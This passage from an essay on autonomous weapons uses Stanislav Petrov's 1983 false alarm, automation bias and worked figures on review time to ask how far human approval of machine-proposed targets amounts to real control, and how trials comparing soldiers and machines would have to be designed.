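On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. A satellite signalled a launch from an American base in Montana, followed by four more. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he had ten minutes to decide whether the attack was real. He had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, but the screens showed only five missiles, and ground radar showed none. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A posthumous honor for the man who saved the world* (2018), the satellite seemed to be working properly, so procedure would have led him to report an attack. He reported a false alarm before he could know it was one. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds.

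Engineers could easily have programmed Petrov's reasons as a rule to distrust any alarm that showed only a few missiles and had no support from radar. They rewrote the software afterwards to filter out the kind of reflections that had caused the alarm, but nobody had thought of the problem in time. Petrov could use knowledge that the designers had left out of the system, which is a strong reason to keep a person involved in decisions where a single unforeseen mistake would be catastrophic.

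But people in the same armed forces had judged wrongly a few weeks earlier, when the Soviet air force shot down a South Korean passenger plane.

Petrov's case shows that a person can correctly overrule a machine under great pressure, and Scharre's shows that soldiers may not even consider a killing that they believe the law allows. Neither case shows how common such restraint is. We would need to know how many officers in Petrov's position would have reported an attack, and nobody can run that experiment. The cases people retell are also unlikely to be typical, because a soldier who does the ordinary thing seldom becomes famous. Petrov himself thought foreigners exaggerated his heroism and said he had been "in the right place at the right moment".

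### Approving a machine's proposal

An army could try to combine the strengths of people and machines by letting a machine propose targets and requiring a person to approve each one. Whether this helps depends on what the person can do in the time available. Scharre said in his Stanford lecture that some governments insist on "meaningful human control" and the Pentagon on "appropriate human judgment", but that nobody had a working definition of either.

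Wood and Rebera list several ways a person may be present without being in control. The person may not understand the system well enough to question it, or may be unable to follow every step. Events may move too fast for anyone to intervene, as they do when computers trade shares. The person may also have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite good reasons to doubt it.

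Arkin describes a related failing that he calls scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect and ignore whatever contradicts it. He thinks this partly explains why the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argues that machines have an advantage here because they need not share this weakness. But it is just as much a problem when a person must approve the machine's targets, because if the machine labels a man as a gunman, the officer expects to see a gunman before she looks at him.

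Petrov had advantages that an officer approving targets may lack. He had ten minutes and a separate source of information, the ground radar. In his regular post he mostly adjusted the system's software, and the system had gone into service before it was ready, so he knew better than most people that it might be wrong. An officer who has seconds, and sees only the pictures the machine has selected to support its proposal, has no independent way to check that proposal.

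Even when a human being approves every attack, the number of people killed by mistake can depend on how long she spends on each decision. Suppose one in ten of a machine's proposals is mistaken, and an officer reviews them for a twelve-hour shift. If she spends ten minutes on each proposal, she can deal with 72, of which about seven will be mistaken. If she catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, she will approve the killing of one or two people who should not die. If she spends only twenty seconds on each, she can deal with 2,160, of which 216 will be mistaken. If she catches only 10 per cent of those mistakes, she will approve the killing of about 194 people who should not die.

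The figures are invented, but they show that it matters how many proposals an officer has to review, as well as whether she reviews them. Wood and Rebera's suggestion to treat judgement as a finite resource fits this example. An army that gives an officer more proposals than she can think about has used up her judgement, though it can still say that she exercised it. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice that a supposed tank is a school bus, but a look that short is much less likely to reveal that an armed man is guarding his sheep.

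Reports from recent wars often leave unclear whether a person was involved in a particular attack, or how long anyone looked at the target. This makes it hard to verify either the claim that officers check each target carefully or the claim that they approve whatever the machine suggests. WGCU reports that Ukrainian civilians say remotely controlled drones have "hunted" them while they shopped or went to school. If they are right, human control did not protect them, and the person flying the drone may have been the main danger.

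A second machine could check the first and, unlike an officer, would not get tired. Wood and Rebera accept that this may be appropriate in some cases, though they think the second machine would lack a person's grasp of the situation. Two systems trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, so the second would approve the first's errors.

Armies could test whether officers judge proposed targets before approving them. Airports test luggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images they see. An army could similarly insert targets it knows are wrong, in a system that cannot fire on them, and count how many its officers reject. If officers approve nearly all the wrong targets, requiring their approval adds hardly any judgement, though it does provide someone to blame.

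### What a convincing trial would have to show

To show that machines meet the conditions for defensive killing, researchers would first have to have soldiers and machines judge the same people in the same circumstances. They would score each kind of judgement separately, because a weapon that never mistakes a tractor for a tank may still shoot people who surrender. The tests would have to include armed men who threaten nobody, threats that a warning shout would end, and attacks that would stop the enemy but also kill the family next door. Independent testers would have to choose the conditions, and some should play an enemy trying to fool the machine. As the guard robots showed, the proportion of innocent people in the tests would also have to match the proportion where the army plans to use the weapon.

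Such a trial would need to be large. Suppose an army wants to be 95 per cent confident that its weapon shoots fewer than one in 1,000 of the people who surrender to it. It would have to stage about 3,000 surrenders without an error, because a weapon with a true error rate of one in 1,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many independent trials (0.999 to the power 3,000). The surrenders would also have to vary, because a machine that handles one correctly will probably do so every time it is repeated. If the manufacturer then changed the software, the result might no longer hold.

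Soldiers are harder to test than machines. They know that nobody will shoot them in an exercise, so they are calmer than they would be in battle and probably judge better. Records from real fighting cover soldiers who were afraid and exhausted, but investigators often cannot establish who the dead were or what the soldier saw. A fair comparison would have to use both exercises and combat records, and would still leave some doubt.

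If machines did clearly better than people at all five judgements, in conditions like those of the intended war, the claim that machines cannot tell who may be killed would be false for that kind of war. The claim would also be false for some purposes if machines did better at only some of the judgements and the army used them only where the others did not arise. For example, a weapon that hunts submarines does not need to recognise a white cloth raised in surrender. If machines did worse at recognising surrender, there would be a strong case against using them on people, whatever their average score. Scharre mentions, but does not endorse, the argument that armies should not build machines to target people at all, because recognising surrender is too hard for a machine.

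Testing cannot settle whether only a moral agent may kill. Tests can measure how often a machine fires when firing is permissible, but the objection is that something is wrong with a machine killing even then. If a robot with a rule against shooting children had been in the soldiers' place on Scharre's mountain, it would have let the girl walk past with her goats, as they did, and would have scored the same on a test. Anyone who thinks the soldiers acted better than the robot has to find the difference in their reasons for not shooting.
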